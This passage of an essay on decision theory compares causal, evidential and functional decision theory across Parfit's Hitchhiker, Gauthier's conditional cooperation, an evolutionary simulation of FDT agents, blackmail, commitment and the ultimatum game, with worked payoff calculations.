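|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | Everybody | $1,000 | $0 |
| $500 | Those who seem honest | $300,700 | $700,000 |
| $800 | Nobody | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The driver reads people equally well in every row, but adopting "pay" helps her only when the trip costs $500. If it costs $200, he would take her anyway. If every traveller reasoned this way, though, nobody would pay and he would stop picking people up. A traveller who thinks others decide as she does may therefore have a reason to pay under EDT and FDT that she doesn't have under CDT.

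### What does the driver need to know?

The driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker wants to know whether the traveller will pay, but detecting lies tells him only whether the traveller sincerely intends to. Barnes (1997), in *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, distinguishes "behaviour games" like Newcomb's problem, in which the payoff depends on a prediction of what the player will do, from "disposition games", in which it depends on a disposition she has. Barnes counts Parfit's Hitchhiker and the toxin puzzle as disposition games.

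A person can have a real disposition to pay and still be more likely not to pay. Barnes argues that people who accept the ordinary theory of rationality can exploit this by managing their weakness of will. The traveller would develop enough resolve to satisfy the driver, but not enough to make her pay. On this view, such people do significantly better than followers of Gauthier in disposition games and marginally worse in behaviour games. If the driver is 99 per cent accurate, a traveller who managed this would have an expected loss of $10,000, which is $990 less than that of someone who pays.

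However, the driver wants the money, and a sincere traveller who changes her mind is no use to him. Barnes observes that it is easy to turn one kind of game into the other, for example by having the billionaire in the toxin puzzle predict whether the person will drink rather than whether she intends to. A driver who has lost $1,000 a few times to travellers who changed their minds has an obvious reason to make the same change and predict whether they will pay.

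### Gauthier's condition for cooperating

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier supposes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. They meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Defectors always defect. Conditional cooperators cooperate with people they recognize as conditional cooperators and defect against everyone else. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, mutual defection 1/3, and being exploited 0.

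Let s be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other when they meet, and q the chance that a defector exploits a conditional cooperator. Without any recognition or exploitation, everyone would get 1/3. A conditional cooperator gains 1/3 when she cooperates with another, and loses 1/3 when a defector exploits her. A defector gains 2/3 when he exploits somebody. Their expected utilities are

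Conditional cooperator: 1/3 + sp/3 − (1 − s)q/3

Defector: 1/3 + 2sq/3

Conditional cooperation is the better principle to adopt when

sp − (1 − s)q > 2sq

sp > (1 + s)q

p/q > 1 + 1/s

This matches Gauthier's general condition. If mutual cooperation is worth m and mutual defection n, he requires p/q to exceed (1 − n)/(m − n) + (1 − s)n/(s(m − n)). For m = 2/3 and n = 1/3, this threshold is 1 + 1/s.

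| Share of conditional cooperators (s) | p must be more than |
|---|---|
| Almost everyone | 2q |
| 1/2 | 3q |
| 1/4 | 5q |
| 1/10 | 11q |

Suppose half the population cooperates conditionally, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2. A conditional cooperator can then expect 0.433 and a defector 0.400. If q rises to 0.3, the conditional cooperator can expect 0.417 and the defector 0.433. A small increase in the risk of exploitation can therefore make defection the better choice, even though p is still well above q.

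The derivation assumes that two conditional cooperators either both recognize each other or both defect. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds the possibility of accidental exploitation, which might happen when only one of them recognizes the other. Suppose each independently recognizes the other with probability a. Averaging over the four possibilities gives each an expected utility of 1/3 + a/3. If b is the chance that a conditional cooperator mistakes a defector for one of her own kind, the condition becomes a/b > 1 + 1/s. With these utilities, accidents don't change the form of Gauthier's result.

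Franssen's other, more serious objection is that Gauthier's argument arguably applies only to a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The condition treats s as given, but if everyone is choosing a principle, s depends on what they choose. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, cooperation is better only if more than a third of the others cooperate. If everybody expects the rest to defect, nobody gains by being the first to cooperate.

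The three theories can disagree about which principle to adopt, even when other people read it afterwards, just as they disagree about acts in the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Suppose an agent expects only a fifth of the others to adopt conditional cooperation, and her choice has no influence on theirs. CDT recommends defecting, which is worth 0.360 to her, compared with 0.333 for cooperating. But suppose she is also convinced that everybody else reasons as she does. EDT and FDT then recommend cooperating, because she can expect 0.6 in a population of cooperators and only 0.333 in a population of defectors.

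### Is it enough to appear principled?

If other people cooperate with an agent because they think she is a conditional cooperator, she could do better by only seeming to be one. A defector who passes for a conditional cooperator with probability g has an expected payoff of 1/3 + 2sg/3. If s is 0.5, p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, pretending is better than cooperating when g exceeds 0.3. If almost everyone else cooperates, the threshold rises to 0.4. So a pretender can do better than an honest person even if people detect the pretence more than half the time. All three theories would then recommend adopting the principle of pretending.

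Gauthier's argument therefore works only if people are good at detecting pretence. They may be, because keeping up an act with many people over many years is difficult, and the simplest way to seem trustworthy may be to become trustworthy. But this depends on human psychology, and a skilled liar can reasonably think she is an exception.

The principle also has to last, or other people can't rely on it. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds that this creates a difficulty for Gauthier, who says that cooperation is both voluntary and a constraint. If a strong habit or a compulsion makes an agent cooperate whether or not she wants to, her cooperation seems involuntary. If she has instead come to prefer cooperating, she is doing what she most wants to do, so she is no longer restraining herself. Her partners needn't care which is the case, as long as she cooperates.

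### A simulation of competing theories

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* simulates a similar situation. Its 10,000 agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs of 10, 7, 4 and 1 are Gauthier's utilities on a different scale. Some agents always cooperate, while others, who represent CDT agents, always defect. FDT agents cooperate only when they have enough evidence that they are facing another FDT agent, whose choice they expect to match their own. Before each game, every agent receives a signal of the other's type that is right 90 per cent of the time. Agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied, those with lower payoffs are more likely to die, and a few change type at random.

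With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents can expect 6.8 per game in the first generation, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. Over several hundred generations, FDT agents take over. When the signal is right only 60 per cent of the time, FDT agents never cooperate and do exactly as well as defectors. They start to win at about 65 per cent. An FDT agent then recognizes another with probability 0.65 and mistakes a defector for one with probability 0.175. The ratio of these probabilities is about 3.7, which satisfies Gauthier's condition if conditional cooperators make up more than about 37 per cent of the population and the rest are defectors.

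In one run, CDT agents started with a large majority, but FDT agents still took over. The FDT agents began to cooperate only when the two groups were about the same size, which happened because agents randomly changed type. Without these changes, CDT agents continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

FDT agents also win quickly in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99 per cent accurate predictor. Their advantage is smaller in a game where everybody tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The simulated CDT agents in this game ignore one another when they estimate the average. With equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents, CDT agents guess 23.68 and FDT agents guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. But CDT doesn't require an agent to ignore what similar agents will do. If the CDT agents had predicted one another correctly, both groups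 would have guessed 20. The paper describes its treatment of CDT here as rather shallow.

The simulation's most important omission is the pretender, an agent that sends the FDT signal and then always defects. A pretender would earn 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 per game against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against one another. Pretenders would therefore spread until FDT agents stopped trusting the signal. The simulation can't produce them because an agent that changes type can only become one of the existing types. The simulation also leaves out EDT agents.

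The paper offers the simulation in the hope of settling some questions about what it means to be rational. The simulation does support the claim that being an FDT agent is beneficial when others can identify an agent's type. But a causal theorist can accept this and still deny, as Parfit does, that acting on a beneficial disposition is always rational.

### Refusing blackmail

An agent who will pay gets help from the driver but becomes a target for a blackmailer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both him and his victim $1,000,000 if it came out. He has written a program that will publish it unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he can't stop the program once it is running. He predicts her perfectly and runs the program only if she would pay.

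If she can adopt a principle before he reads her, all three theories recommend "refuse", because he will then leave her alone. If the program is already running, CDT and EDT recommend paying $1,000 to save $1,000,000. FDT recommends refusing, because he would not have run the program if her function returned "refuse". (CDT refused to pay in the case of the termites, but here paying would prevent the damage.)

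FDT doesn't recommend refusing at any price. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses even when she knows he has made a mistake. If his error rate were 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011 per cent for the second rate, presumably by mistake, since the two options are equal at 0.1 per cent.)

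The more a failed threat would cost the blackmailer, the more confident he has to be that she will pay. If it would cost him c dollars, the threat is worthwhile when the chance that she will pay exceeds c/(1,000 + c). With c at $1,000,000, he needs to be 99.9 per cent sure of her. With c at $100, a chance of about 9 per cent is enough. Somebody who has adopted "refuse" but gives in one time in ten is therefore worth threatening if failure would cost him $100, but not if it would cost him $1,000,000.

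A principle of refusing also doesn't deter a blackmailer who never reads it. Let k be the probability that he threatens his target without reading her principle, and suppose that he otherwise reads it perfectly. Someone whose principle is to pay loses $1,000 either way, while someone whose principle is to refuse loses $1,000,000 × k on average. Refusing is therefore the better principle only if k is below 0.001. If publication would cost her only $5,000, refusing would be better for any k below 0.2.

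She also can't adopt "never hand over money that nobody can make me pay", because she would then be stuck in the desert. A natural alternative is to pay people who leave her better off than if they had never come along, and to refuse everyone else. She would then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. But the principle needs a further clause for the driver whose trip costs only $200, because he leaves her better off but would have rescued her even if she were going to refuse.

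### Who commits first?

A blackmailer with interests can also adopt a principle of threatening everybody and carrying out every threat, whatever he expects them to do. If each side can adopt either of two principles, the results are as follows:

| | She has adopted "refuse" | She has adopted "pay" |
|---|---|---|
| He threatens only those who will pay | No threat, and nobody loses anything | She loses $1,000 and he gains $1,000 |
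| He threatens everybody | Each loses $1,000,000 | She loses $1,000 and he gains $1,000 |

If she adopts "refuse" first and he can see this, his best response is to threaten only those who will pay, so he leaves her alone. If he commits to threatening everybody first and she can see this, her best response is to adopt "pay". If they both commit to their tougher principles before either can see the other's choice, they get the worst result in the table.

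A commitment affects the other person only if he learns of it before making his own, so committing first isn't enough. A victim who never opens letters from strangers may be safer than one who reads them carefully, as long as blackmailers know she doesn't open them.

None of the three theories determines who is responding to whom. Under CDT, a blackmail victim should refuse if the principle she adopts will influence the blackmailer's, and pay if he is already committed. Under EDT, her choice depends on what adopting each principle would indicate about him, and therefore on what she believes about how blackmailers choose.

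FDT's recommendation to the person being threatened depends on whether the threatener's principle depends on the output of her decision function. Suppose he committed himself to threatening everybody only because he worked out that she would then give in. He wouldn't have done so if her function had returned "refuse", so FDT recommends refusing, even after he has committed himself. If he threatens everybody out of habit, his principle doesn't depend on her, and FDT recommends paying.

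Now suppose that the blackmailer follows FDT as well. He can reason that if his function returned "threaten everybody", his victim would have foreseen it and given in. Each of them treats the other's principle as a response to their own, and if both act on this, both lose $1,000,000. FDT's formula starts from a graph of what depends on what, but has no rule for drawing one when each side's choice is supposed to depend on the other's. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents avoid giving others an incentive to extort them. That is true when the blackmailer only responds to what he predicts, but it doesn't follow when he is trying to make his victim respond to him.

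Judging principles from an earlier standpoint doesn't help the agent, because the predictor can do the same. If each chooses a moment before the other had committed to anything, neither has a better claim to have been first.

### Is FDT a theory of commitment?

Some recent defences of FDT present it as a theory of commitment instead of a theory of rational choice. On this view, an agent should resolve now to act in every future situation in the way it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. She will then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. She needn't claim that her choice changes the past, or even that paying is rational once she is safe. She pays because she resolved to, much as someone might get up early because she told herself to the night before.

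This makes FDT's advice easier to accept, and it fits the agreement among the three theories, all of which can recommend useful commitments. But like any commitment made at a particular time, the resolution can't influence earlier predictions. Defenders answer that hardly anyone's earlier self was predicted in enough detail for this to matter. That is probably true of most people, but an agent who has just learned that a predictor examined her last year can't rely on it.

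The resolution is also less definite than it sounds. A rich neighbour could have offered her a fortune to become someone who gives $100 to every stranger in a red hat. If he had, it would have been good to commit herself, but he didn't, and she has no reason to give strangers money. So she needs to know which imaginary opportunities count. Blackmailers can also make the same resolution. If one of them would have done well to commit himself to threatening everybody, he keeps his resolution by making the threats, while she keeps hers by refusing.

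### Is prediction just a game?

Another recent proposal treats some predictors as players in a game. It distinguishes a predictor who forecasts what an agent will do, without letting her see the forecast, from one who forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise. The driver is the second kind, because he asks what the traveller would do in a city she may never reach. On this proposal, we can treat his prediction as another player's move, which he makes because it is his best response to her principle.

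The bomb case looks more ordinary when the predictor is a person with interests. Suppose a criminal can lock up a company's data and demand $100, but loses money if the company refuses. He therefore attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company that refuses on principle nearly always escapes attack, but very rarely he misjudges it and it suffers a terrible loss. Defenders of functional decision theory compare this loss to the death of an agent who takes the box with the bomb in it.

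Game theorists have long disagreed about whether to carry out such a policy, so the comparison doesn't settle the question. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who will reject a low offer can expect a better one if the proposer knows this about her. But if he offers her $1 anyway, rejecting it costs her a dollar. Under the usual analysis of players who care only about money, each choice must be best at the point where the player makes it, so she should accept.

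A predictor with a motive can also commit himself to a response in the hope of changing what people do, which Newcomb's predictor never does. For example, the proposer can commit himself to offering $1 whatever the responder's principle is. If she learns this before adopting a principle, CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend "accept", unless she thinks he made the commitment because he expected her to give in.
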